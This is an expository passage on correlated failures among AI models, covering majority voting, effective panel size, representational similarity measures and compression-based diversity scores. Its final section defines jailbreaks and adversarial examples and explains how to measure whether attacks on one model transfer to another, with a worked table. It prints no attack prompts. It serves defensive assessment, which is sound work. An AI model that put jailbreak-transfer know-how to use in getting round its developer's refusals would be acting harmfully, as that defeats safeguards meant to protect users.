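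The vote of three independent models with the same accuracy would be right 64.8% of the time. Of the 28 arrangements, the vote was more accurate than that in 12, as accurate as a single model in 11, and less accurate than a single model in 5. These counts are weak evidence of how often voting helps in practice, since real models need not produce the arrangements equally often.

The possible harm is smaller for more accurate models. Suppose a model C joins A and B, and each of the three fails on 100 of the 1,000 questions. The vote is wrong only when at least two models are wrong, so their 300 failures can cause at most 150 wrong votes. If no two models failed on the same question, there would be no wrong votes, and if the models failed independently, there would be about 28. But A and B share 40 failures, so the vote must be wrong on at least 40 questions, whichever questions C fails on.

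Kuncheva, Whitaker and Shipp (2003), in *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion*, derived such limits for larger groups. They found that the greatest improvement requires every pair of models to have the same negative dependence. Ruta and Gabrys (2002), in *A theoretical analysis of the limits of majority voting errors*, consider negatively correlated classifiers very unlikely in real problems, which makes most of the possible benefit unattainable in practice.

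### When one right decision is enough

In the arrangement that is worst for a vote, at least one model is right on every question. That arrangement would be ideal for a qualified job applicant who applies to three firms, each with its own model, because the applicant needs only one firm to make the right decision.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how to train k models so that they are unlikely to all get the same person wrong. Let q be the probability that a single training run produces a model that gets a given person wrong. If each of k firms trained its model on its own independent data, all k models would get that person wrong with probability q^k. With q = 0.1 and three firms, that is one in a thousand. The paper examines how close the firms can get to q^k if they share one dataset.

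The answer depends on why a model fails. A q of 0.1 could mean that one dataset in ten is misleading about this person, so that every model trained on it fails. Three models trained on the same dataset would then fail together 10% of the time, and retraining on it would not help. It could also mean that, on any dataset, random choices during training cause one run in ten to fail. Three runs with independent random choices would then fail together only 0.1% of the time.

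Cohen and colleagues prove that, in some learning problems, no training method can avoid the first kind of failure without more data. In their example, in effect, a small group of qualified people may be missing from the dataset. If the group makes up one in 1,000 of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people will include none of its members about 37% of the time. Training more models on such a sample does not help, because none of them has evidence that people in the group are qualified. Cutting the chance of missing the group to 1% takes a sample of about 4,600 people, and cutting it to 0.01% takes about 9,200. In general, reducing the joint failure probability to γ can require the amount of data to grow in proportion to log(1/γ).

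They also prove that repeated training on one dataset does work if the training method is replicable. Here that means that, with the random choices held fixed, training on two different samples gives the same prediction for a person with probability at least 1 − ρ. Failures then come mainly from the random choices, which each new run can make afresh. If q is below one-half, the probability that all k models fail is at most

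(2q + √ρ)^k

for all but a share √ρ of the datasets that the firms might have drawn.

This guarantee is weak unless ρ is very small. With q = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and three models, the formula gives 0.027, but it may fail for up to 10% of datasets. Including those datasets raises the overall bound to about 0.13, worse than the 0.1 for a single model. With ρ = 0.0001, the overall bound falls to about 0.02. But the amount of data needed for replicable training grows roughly as 1/ρ² or faster, so Cohen and colleagues advise giving each model its own sample unless there is another reason to want replicability.

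Training two models on separate halves of a dataset can give a better guarantee against joint failure than training one model on all of it and using it twice. Cohen and colleagues show this by applying an existing theorem, assuming that some rule available to the models classifies everyone correctly. Each model learns from less data, but the best upper bound on their average joint failure rate is lower than the standard worst-case bound for the single model. The advantage grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. Without a perfect rule, the theorem does not apply, and models trained on separate data could still share nearly all their failures.

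Sharing a pretrained model is another source of joint failure. Suppose half of the pretrained models a developer might produce would fail some applicant 20% of the time after fine-tuning, and the other half would never do so. The average failure rate is still 10%. Three firms that each start from a separately trained model would all fail the applicant 0.1% of the time, as before. If they start from the same model, they would all fail the applicant 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.4% of the time, even if each fine-tunes on its own data.

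## How many independent models a panel is worth

When models' errors are correlated, each extra model adds less information than an independent one would. The effective number of models measures this loss as how many fully independent models would carry the same information as the correlated group.

### From correlation to a count

Suppose n models make errors with the same variance v, and any two of them have an error correlation of ρ. The variance of their summed errors consists of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρv. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

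(v / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

An average of m independent models would have a variance of v / m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This m is the effective number. Survey statisticians use the same formula when they interview people in clusters, since neighbours tend to give similar answers. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, applied the idea to correlated sources of information. As *Why Are Experts Correlated?* explains, they looked for the number of independent experts that would give a decision maker the same error variance as the correlated ones. They found that the upper limit on this number tends to be very low.

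The upper limit is 1/ρ, which m approaches as n grows:

| Error correlation | 3 models | 9 models | 21 models | No limit on models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 21 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.33 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

When each answer is marked right or wrong, the average is the share of models that fail on an item, and ρ is phi. A and B have a phi of 0.33, so together they are worth 1.5 independent models. If they never failed together, phi would be −0.11 and they would be worth 2.25.

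The ceiling is especially low for repeated answers from one model. In the Fermi estimates, errors in answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 answers are worth only 1.1 independent ones. Averaging them would cut the root-mean-square error by at most about 5%. Fortuna and Bertalanič calculate that 30 unbiased, independent answers would cut the error by 57–85%, depending on the model and the measure of error. Errors from their 15 different models had a correlation of 0.591, so one answer from each would be worth 1.6 independent answers.

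The effective number cannot replace the joint failure rate. Raising A's failure rate of 0.1 to the power of 1.5, the effective number for A and B, gives 32 shared failures in 1,000, but the two models have 40. For larger groups this estimate can be much further off, because pairwise correlations do not determine how often all members fail together. The ceiling assumes that new models will be as correlated with the group as its present members are with each other, so a model with unusual errors would raise it.

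### Unequal correlations

In practice, some pairs of models are more alike than others. If the models fail equally often, putting the average correlation into the formula still gives the right variance for an equally weighted average. But the average correlation can hide a cluster of near-copies.

Alternatively, we can divide n by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, the table of correlations between all pairs of models. This eigenvalue is the largest variance that a weighted sum of the models' standardised errors can have when the squared weights add up to 1. It is 1 if no two models are correlated and n if all of them fail on exactly the same items. When every pair has the same correlation ρ, it is 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so the two versions agree. Otherwise, the eigenvalue version gives the same number or a lower one.

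Suppose four of six models are copies of each other, and the other two fail independently of the copies and of each other. The average correlation is 0.4, so the first version gives 2 effective models. The largest eigenvalue is 4, so the second gives 1.5. Both results are below 3, the number of different models, because the copies hold four of the six votes. If the copies shared one vote, the group would be worth 3 models. An assessor who finds a low effective number should check whether a few near-copies are responsible before concluding that the whole group is alike.

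### A panel of nine judges

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) calculated both versions for nine models from seven families, released in 2024 and 2025. In the main test, the models had to decide whether the first of two statements implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label served as the answer key. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of three datasets labelled this way, one of which instead asked for a choice between two explanations.

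On the main dataset, the average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent votes (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). The version that uses the largest eigenvalue, which was 4.17, gives 2.16. At the same average correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most about 2.6 votes.

The judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. To predict how well independent judges would have done, Kohli measured how often each judge chose each label given the correct one, then simulated votes by drawing each judge's label separately at those rates. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real one.

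All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. On about half of these, the panel answered that the statements contradicted each other, although that was the right answer for only 16.5% of all items. The panel was unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of them, so 9% of its unanimous verdicts were wrong.

Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation. It averaged 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

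Kohli also tried weighting the votes. Weights based on accuracy and the Dawid–Skene method closed at most 11% of the gap on any dataset. Weights based on the correlations between judges closed 21% on a test of preferences between two answers, but made the panel worse on another dataset. Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote. The example of the four copies shows that this isn't true of every panel, but it may well be true of this one, whose correlations were spread across most of the judges.

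### Human disagreement as a measure of difficulty

Kohli allowed for difficulty by dividing the items into three groups by how much the human labellers disagreed, then estimating the judges' error rates separately in each. This accounted for only 6.8% of the gap, and using ten groups raised the figure to 13.5%. But Jo and colleagues found that allowing for difficulty removed most of the excess correlation between language models.

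The difference comes mainly from how difficulty was estimated. Jo and colleagues used the models' own results, so errors the models share can be counted as difficulty. Kohli used human disagreement, which does not depend on the judges' errors. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors within the three groups, which preserves the effect of human-rated difficulty but breaks any other link between judges. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06.

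Five of the 51 items that every judge got wrong were in the third of the dataset on which people disagreed least, so these five failures look like shared weaknesses. But low disagreement among people may not mean that an item is easy. People can agree on an item that requires careful reading, and a model that reads carelessly will get it wrong even if it has nothing in common with the other judges.

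Some of the judges' shared "errors" were probably defensible answers, because on 22 of the 51 items fewer than half of the people had chosen the official label. Disputed labels do not explain the whole result, however, since the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

### More prompts or more models

A developer can easily enlarge a panel by giving the same model several prompts. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models with three prompts each to check stated attributes, such as a product's colour, against the descriptions of 12,726 products. The resulting 21 judges had an average error correlation of 0.36 and were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between two prompts for the same model, but 0.34 between different models. Accordingly, three models with one prompt each were more accurate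 on average (91.8%) than one model with three prompts (89.9%).

The full panel scored 95.2% and its best judge 92.1%. In Kohli's main test, a panel with a similar effective number beat its best judge by only 0.2 points. A buyer therefore can't tell from the effective number alone whether voting will beat the best member.

The answer key also favoured this panel. A program had generated each product description to fit an intended label, and Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label without expert review whenever the panel's vote matched it, which happened for 89% of products. The panel was therefore always scored as correct on those products. Their audit of 400 such cases implies that about 2% of all products had a wrong label that matched the panel's vote. Any judge that correctly disagreed with the panel on these products was scored as wrong, so the panel's true lead over its best judge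 is probably smaller than 3 points.

### Voting among programs

Voting can also combine AI-written programs. Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, trying 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language. Forty-eight programs passed the acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed in the million random tests that followed.

Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, whereas independence would predict 115. Most of the 115 comes from one program that failed 10,469 times and so would often have failed alongside others by chance. Without that program, independence would predict about 31 joint failures, and the actual number would be more than ten times that.

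Ron and colleagues then took a majority vote in each of the 17,296 possible groups of three. The mean number of failures was 387 for single programs and 131 for groups. The bad program accounts for much of this improvement, because two better programs can outvote it. Without it, the mean for single programs is about 173, so the benefit of voting among the rest is much smaller than the drop from 387 to 131.

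Nearly all the failures that survived voting came from the same block of 419 tests. The most common mistake in the programs was to calculate the circle passing through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them. It appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several coding tools.

The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs (37.5%) failed on the whole block. A group of three fails there if it contains at least two of these programs, as 31% of groups do. Voting therefore did little against this shared mistake, reducing the average number of failures on the block only from 157 to 131. It removed almost all the other failures because it was very effective against mistakes that individual programs made on their own.

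Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, proposed a measure of how much of the possible benefit a group obtains. They call it redundancy effectiveness:

(group's reliability − average member's reliability) / (reliability if independent − average member's reliability).

The measure is 1 if the group does as well as independent members would, 0 if voting adds nothing, and negative if voting does harm. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five languages, using three prompt styles. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. They counted a remaining program as reliable on a problem if it passed every test, and a group as reliable if, for every test, a majority of its members passed.

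Average reliability was 0.88 for single programs, 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. Redundancy effectiveness was 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five, less than half of the possible gain. Five programs that failed independently would have reached a reliability of roughly 0.95.

Using different models mattered most for effectiveness. In groups of five, effectiveness was 0.44 with a mixture of models and 0.24 when one model wrote all the programs. But the single-model groups were more reliable (0.94 versus 0.91), because strong models had supplied more of the programs that survived the basic tests. Choosing groups by effectiveness alone could therefore lead to worse programs.

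The independent prediction also treats all tests for a problem as equally hard. Some of the missing gain must come from tests that catch most programs, so shared defects do not account for the whole gap between an effectiveness of 0.44 and 1. Kohli's prediction partly accounts for difficulty, and his panel had a much lower effectiveness of 0.17, gaining 4.5 percentage points over its average judge out of a possible 26.5.

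### Voting compared with the best model

A panel's vote may be more accurate than its average member but less accurate than its best one. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*. The majority vote scored 0.843, compared with 0.746 for the average model. But Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 0.905, and three other models also beat the vote.

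At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which made it easier for them to outvote a model that was right. Some of these shared failures came from the test itself. Two of the ten hardest questions concerned a document that the models had not received, and another had a faulty answer option. Manrique and colleagues tried only a simple majority vote, so their results don't establish their broader claim that no method of combining the answers without an answer key could recover the knowledge spread across the models.

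The table compares the vote with the average member and the best member in each of the five studies. It uses the main dataset for Kohli and groups of five for Nogueira and colleagues.

| Study | Average member | Best member | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine judges | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Scarinci and colleagues, 21 judges | 88.0% | 92.1% | 95.2% |
| Manrique and colleagues, 15 models | 74.6% | 90.5% | 84.3% |
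| Nogueira and colleagues, five programs | 88% | 98% | 91% |
| Ron and colleagues, three programs | 387 failures per million | none | 131 failures per million |

Voting beat the average member every time, but it clearly beat the best member only in the study whose answer key favoured the panel. On Kohli's other two datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Redundancy mostly protected against choosing a poor model, which is valuable to a buyer who can't tell which model is best. A buyer with enough questions with known answers to identify the best model would usually have done better to use it alone.

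A person can also use a panel's disagreements to decide which answers to check. In Kohli's main test, the panel was right on 90.9% of the items where it was unanimous and 63.1% of the others. Someone who reviewed every item with any disagreement would have seen about 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but would have had to read 681 of the 1,000 items.

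## Predicting shared failures from representations and unrelated outputs

Counting shared failures takes many questions with known answers. Models A and B shared only 40 mistakes across 1,000 questions, and a buyer whose work has no answer key would have to pay experts to write one. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper ways to predict whether two models will fail together. These include comparing the models' internal activations, which requires access to their weights, and comparing their replies to unrelated prompts, which requires only their inputs and outputs.

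### Comparing internal activations

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. If we run n inputs through a model and record a layer with d units, we get an n × d activation matrix, with one row per input. For language models, researchers usually record the activations at the last token of the input or average them over all tokens. They can do this without knowing the right answers for the inputs.

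Measures of representational similarity compare how the inputs lie relative to one another in each model's matrix. They don't compare the matrices column by column, because the models may have different numbers of units and the order of the units is arbitrary. Let X and Y be two models' matrices for the same inputs, after subtracting each column's average.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for comparing networks, starts with a table for each model that gives the inner product of every pair of inputs' activations. An inner product is large when the model represents two inputs in a similar way. CKA measures how well the two tables line up, which works out as

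CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It stays the same if we rotate all of one model's activations or multiply them all by one number. It depends mostly on the directions in which the activations vary most, so it can miss differences in the others.

Procrustes distance comes from rotating one model's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible, then adding up the squared gaps that remain:

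Procrustes distance = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖\*.

Here ‖·‖\* is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how much it stretches space along its main directions. If we scale both matrices so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1, the distance runs from 0 to 2. Like CKA, the distance does not change under rotation, but it gives more weight than CKA does to directions with less variance.

For nearest-neighbour overlap, we list the k inputs whose activations are closest to a given input in each model, then count how many are on both lists:

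overlap = average over inputs of (shared neighbours / k).

This measure uses only which inputs are close together, so it would miss a change in how far apart two distant groups of inputs lie.

### Identical representations and different answers

None of these measures depends on what the model does next with its activations. Suppose two models represent four yes-or-no questions identically, each as a pair of numbers. Model 1's last layer answers yes if the first number is positive, and model 2's does so if the second is.

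| Question | Activations in both models | Right answer | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | (1, −1) | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | no | no | no |

CKA is 1, Procrustes distance is 0 and every input has the same neighbours in both models. Each model fails on one question in four, yet they never fail together. If model 2 had also used the first number, both would have failed on question 3, and all three measures would have been the same.

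Different representations can also lead to the same answers. Suppose we copy model 1, multiply the first number in the copy's representation by 10, and have the copy's last layer divide it by 10. The copy gives the same answer as model 1 to every question, but CKA between the two falls to 0.71 and Procrustes distance rises to 0.45.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that simple two-layer linear networks can have similar representations without similar behaviour, and vice versa. They also found that networks that still work after small random changes to their weights are much more constrained and must use representations suited to the task. Representation and behaviour may therefore be more closely linked in trained models than the first result suggests, but only experiments can settle how closely.

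### Tests against behaviour

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, checked whether the measures respond to damage. They took the last layer of BERT, an early language model, and gradually deleted the directions in which its activations varied least. For each measure, the baseline was the distance between copies of BERT trained from different random starting points. CKA distance did not exceed its baseline until 97% of the directions were gone. By then, a classifier that used the activations to judge the sentiment of film reviews had fallen from 80% accuracy to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Procrustes distance exceeded its baseline sooner, when about 85% of the directions were gone and accuracy was about 70%.

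They then took the most accurate model or layer in each of several sets and tested whether the others in the set differed more from it in accuracy when their representations were further from its own. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly.

| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and random start | Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 |
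| Deleted directions and random start | Film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Random choices in fine-tuning | Sentences that defeat a common shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Random choices in pretraining and fine-tuning | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Random choices in pretraining and fine-tuning | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Random choices in training image models | Corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The high correlations come from comparing different layers or deliberately damaged ones. A buyer compares complete models that developers trained separately. The tests closest to that, in the last three rows, gave correlations near zero or not far above it. Even a high correlation would not have shown whether representations can predict shared failures, because these tests concern differences in accuracy. A and B have the same accuracy, so their difference is zero however many failures they share.

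*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a larger benchmark, with 24 similarity measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets. One of its six tests is closer to what an assessor needs, because it compares representations with differences in the models' individual outputs. But that test used ten models per dataset that differed only in their random choices, so the results may not carry over to models from different companies. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) reran the benchmark to test a new family of measures, and describes the performance of similarity measures as very task-dependent.

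Other work doesn't identify a clearly best measure either. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, found few studies of how representational similarity relates to behaviour, and these favoured different measures. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another to test whether the second could use the first's activations. The results sometimes differed considerably from those of a variant of CKA.

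### Convergence with scale

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared way of representing the world. It treats images and text as projections of one underlying reality. If errors converged along with representations, that would fit the finding by Goel et al. and Kim et al. that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

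Part of the evidence for convergence came from the size of the models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that CKA is above zero even for unrelated activations and rises with the number of units. For pure noise, with n inputs and d units in each model, it is about d / (n + d). With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.5 for 1,000 units and 0.8 for 4,000. Deeper models also tend to score higher by chance, because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. Nearest-neighbour overlap has a much lower chance level, k / (n − 1) for k neighbours, which is about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs.

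Gröger and colleagues correct for chance by shuffling the rows of one matrix, so that its inputs no longer match the other's, and recalculating the score many times. The score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed becomes the new zero:

calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold).

A CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, and any score below the threshold becomes 0. If the original score was the highest among many pairs of layers, the researchers also take the highest score among those pairs after each shuffle.

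They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of one language model and one vision model, using 1,024 images with matching text. Before calibration, CKA correlated with the language model's capability at 0.86. Calibration reduced this correlation to 0.45, and reduced the one for Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Better models thus seem to agree more about which inputs are close to each other, but there is little evidence that the overall arrangement of inputs converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also argues that the original claim leaves unclear what is converging.

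If two models place the same questions close together, that is weak evidence that they make the same errors, because their last layers can still divide those questions differently, as they did in models 1 and 2.

### Representations and errors in language models

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared activations with answers directly. Fourteen language models answered 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated CKA separately on different groups of questions:

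| Questions on which the two models | CKA |
|---|---|
| were both right | 0.897 |
| were split, one right and one wrong | 0.935 |
| were both wrong | 0.959 |
| gave the same answer | 0.906 |
| gave different answers | 0.951 |

The two models' activations were more alike when their answers differed, which is the opposite of what a useful predictor of shared answers would show. Some of this may be an artefact, because the groups varied in size and uncalibrated CKA tends to rise as the number of questions falls. But nearest-neighbour overlap, which has a low chance level, was also higher on questions most models got wrong (0.645) than on those most got right (0.584). Mathematics was an exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard questions and 0.89 on easy ones.

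Usama and Chang also divided each model's layers at the point where its activations first indicated whether its answer would be right. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models represented the questions similarly but diverged as they produced answers, so comparing early layers is a poor way to predict what they will answer. In a separate comparison, models with random weights scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from the architecture rather than training.

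Activations contain some information about failure. Usama and Chang trained a simple classifier on one model's activations to predict whether that model would be right, then used it to predict whether another model would be right. Its predictions for the other model were correct 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome.

The similarity of two models' activations does correlate with some of their behaviour. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) reports on games played by 23 open-weight models in all 276 possible pairings, including each model with itself. In one game, a model had to guess its partner's secret word from a one-word hint. After adjusting for each model's own tendencies, the most similar pair made about 66% more correct guesses than the least similar pair. More similar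 pairs also wrote less original stories. The association was strongest for similarity in early layers, which Potter and colleagues think may reflect a shared grasp of words and their meanings.

Two sizes of Gemma 3 had the lowest CKA of all the pairs, 0.106, but this doesn't show that they fail independently. An assessor would need to know whether pairs with more similar activations share more wrong answers than other pairs, and neither Potter and colleagues nor Usama and Chang tested this. Shared representations are also one proposed reason why an attack on one model may work on another.

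### Changing CKA without changing the answers

An input whose activations lie far from all the others has a very large inner product with itself, which can dominate the table of inner products that CKA uses. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) recorded an image-recognition network's activations for 10,000 images, then shifted the activations for one image. CKA between the original and altered activations fell sharply once the shift was large enough, even though the activations for the other 9,999 images were unchanged.

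Moving the activations for a whole class of images had a similar effect over a shorter distance. The researchers chose a direction that did not carry the activations across the boundaries between classes. CKA fell almost to zero, although one linear classifier could still sort both the original and the altered activations with over 90% accuracy. Such a shift has no effect on a network's next layer if that layer's weights are zero in that direction. Someone could therefore make a copy of model A that gives the same answers as A but has a CKA with it close to zero.

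Davari and colleagues also changed CKA by retraining a network to keep its original outputs while bringing the CKA between its layers closer to a chosen pattern. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5% when they made all the layers look as similar as possible, and to 85.4% when they made them look as different as possible. Producing patterns in the shape of a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

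They recommend using CKA alongside other measures, and taking particular care when nobody knows how a model was trained. Nearest-neighbour overlap, for example, would show that a class of images had merely moved as a block, because most images would keep the same neighbours. No measure of this kind helps with a closed model, because an outside assessor usually cannot see its activations.

### Compressing answers to unrelated prompts

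Tieman and Markou need only the text that models produce. They suppose that two models that generate text in similar ways will tend to make similar mistakes, and they use a file compressor to measure the similarity. A compressor shortens text by exploiting its patterns. If two answers share patterns, compressing them together saves space. Let C(x) be the compressed length of answer x, and C(xy) the compressed length of x followed by y. The compression distance is

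(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / (the larger of C(x) and C(y)).

Suppose x compresses to 400 bytes and y to 500. If the two compress to 900 bytes together, compressing them jointly saves nothing and the distance is 1. If they compress to 700, the distance is (700 − 400) / 500 = 0.6.

Tieman and Markou collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. For every prompt and pair of models, they matched the answers one to one and averaged the distances between matched answers. This raw distance also depends on how long the answers are and which characters they contain. To remove these effects, they shuffled the bytes of every answer 20 times, which preserves its length and characters but not their order, and calculated the distances again.

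For each prompt, they then fitted a straight line that predicts a pair's raw distance from its shuffled distance. The pair's score is its actual distance minus its predicted distance, averaged over the 100 prompts. A positive score means that the order and structure of the two models' answers differ more than length and characters predict.

Pairs with a greater raw distance shared slightly more wrong answers, and the association was stronger for the distance in the shuffled control. A greater difference went with fewer shared errors only after the prediction was subtracted. Tieman and Markou suggest that the characters in an answer mostly reflect vocabulary and formatting, which have little to do with how a model solves problems.

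### The measure of shared wrong answers

The score would be useful only if it predicted failures on other tasks, so Tieman and Markou compared it with shared wrong answers on ten benchmarks that had nothing to do with the prompts. Their measure is the one that gave 15% for A and B earlier: of the questions that at least one model gets wrong, the share on which both give the same wrong answer. The share expected by chance is

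p(A) × p(B) / (p(A) + p(B) − p(A) × p(B)) × h.

The fraction is the chance that two independent models are both wrong when at least one is. For A and B, it is 0.01 / 0.19, or 5.3%. The factor h is how often wrong answers from the other models in the study match each other. If h were one-half, the expected share would be 2.6%. Dividing the excess over this expected share by the largest possible excess gives a chance-adjusted agreement of (0.15 − 0.026) / (1 − 0.026), or about 0.13.

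This baseline allows for wrong answers that attract most models, but not for differences in difficulty between questions.

### Results for 38 models

Tieman and Markou calculated a partial rank correlation between the compression score and shared wrong answers. A negative correlation means that model pairs with higher scores tend to share fewer errors than other pairs with similar accuracy and similar differences in meaning between their answers. The average over the ten benchmarks was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. The correlation was negative on every benchmark, but only four of the ten intervals excluded zero. It was strongest on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions (−0.452), and close to zero on school mathematics problems (−0.031).

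Squaring the average gives 0.047, so the score accounts for about 5% of the variation in the pairs' ranks that remains after allowing for accuracy and meaning. At the ends of the interval, that share would be 1.5% and 9.5%. Assuming a roughly bell-shaped relationship, if two pairs of models were alike in accuracy and meaning, the pair with the higher score would share fewer wrong answers about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

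The estimated correlation also depends on the choice of embedding model and compressor. The researchers measured differences in meaning with an embedding model, which turns text into numbers that reflect what it says. With two stronger embedding models, the correlation weakened to −0.128 and −0.106. With gzip, a common compressor that makes less use of the order of the text, it was −0.070, and the interval included zero. Combining gzip with the stronger embedding models made the correlation slightly positive.

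Another version of the score was more reliable. It removes each model's own typical level from both the compression distances and the shared errors, leaving only what is specific to the pair. Its average correlation was between −0.21 and −0.28 for every combination of compressor and embedding model. An assessor comparing pairs would do better to start with this version, though it still explains less than a tenth of the remaining variation in shared errors.

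With accuracy held fixed, differences in meaning alone were almost uncorrelated with shared errors (−0.019). Two models may therefore say different things in reply to open-ended prompts and still make the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou also compared their score with a method that infers models' family trees from their outputs.

### Choosing groups of five

A weak association between pairs can still help in choosing a group. Tieman and Markou ranked all 501,942 possible groups of five models by an effective number of distinct members based on the compression score. They compared the 200 most diverse groups with random groups of similar accuracy. A group answered a question only if at least three members agreed. Per 100 questions, the random groups gave 12.7 wrong answers and the diverse groups 11.4, about a tenth fewer (95% interval for the difference, 0.35 to 2.17). The diverse groups also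 gave more correct answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6, which accounts for about two-thirds of the reduction in wrong answers. The rest of the reduction came from leaving more questions unanswered.

When the rule required four members to agree, the diverse groups answered fewer questions but were no more accurate on those they answered. The diverse groups had slightly fewer questions that all five members got wrong, by 0.39 per 100.

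The comparison with groups of similar accuracy required benchmark questions with known answers, so a buyer who used the compression score alone might choose diverse but weaker models. The comparison also doesn't show whether a diverse group would beat its best member. A buyer with many candidates of similar accuracy could use the score to decide which combinations to test first, since collecting 5,000 ungraded answers from each model may cost less than writing an answer key. The buyer would still need questions with known answers to choose between the finalists, because even a large difference in score is only weak evidence of how many failures a particular pair will share.

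## Do attacks on one model work on another?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce harmful content its developer trained it to refuse. Both matter to anyone relying on two models, because attackers deliberately look for failures that may rarely happen by chance. Suppose A and B share a weakness that one ordinary question in ten million would trigger. A test on 1,000 questions would almost certainly miss it, and it would do little harm in normal use, but someone who found it could trigger it in both models as often as they liked. Random testing only measures how often two models fail together by chance, so an assessor who wants to know how often they fail together under attack can check whether attacks on one also work on the other.

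### The transfer rate

Researchers call the model that an attacker worked on the source, and the other model the target. The transfer rate from A to B is

attacks made for A that beat both A and B / attacks made for A that beat A.

The rate from A to B is B's conditional failure rate, measured on attacks that succeeded against A instead of on A's ordinary failures. The rate from B to A uses a different set of attacks, so the two rates can differ widely.

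A high transfer rate may only mean that the target is easy to attack. To allow for this, an assessor can also try attacks made for no particular model and use their success rate as a baseline:

adjusted rate = (transfer rate − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

Suppose testers find 200 attacks that beat A and 200 that beat B, then try each set on the other model.

| | From A to B | From B to A |
|---|---|---|
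| Attacks that beat the source | 200 | 200 |
| Of these, attacks that also beat the target | 60 | 120 |
| Transfer rate | 30% | 60% |
| Target's failure rate on attacks made for no particular model | 10% | 50% |
| Adjusted transfer rate | 22% | 20% |

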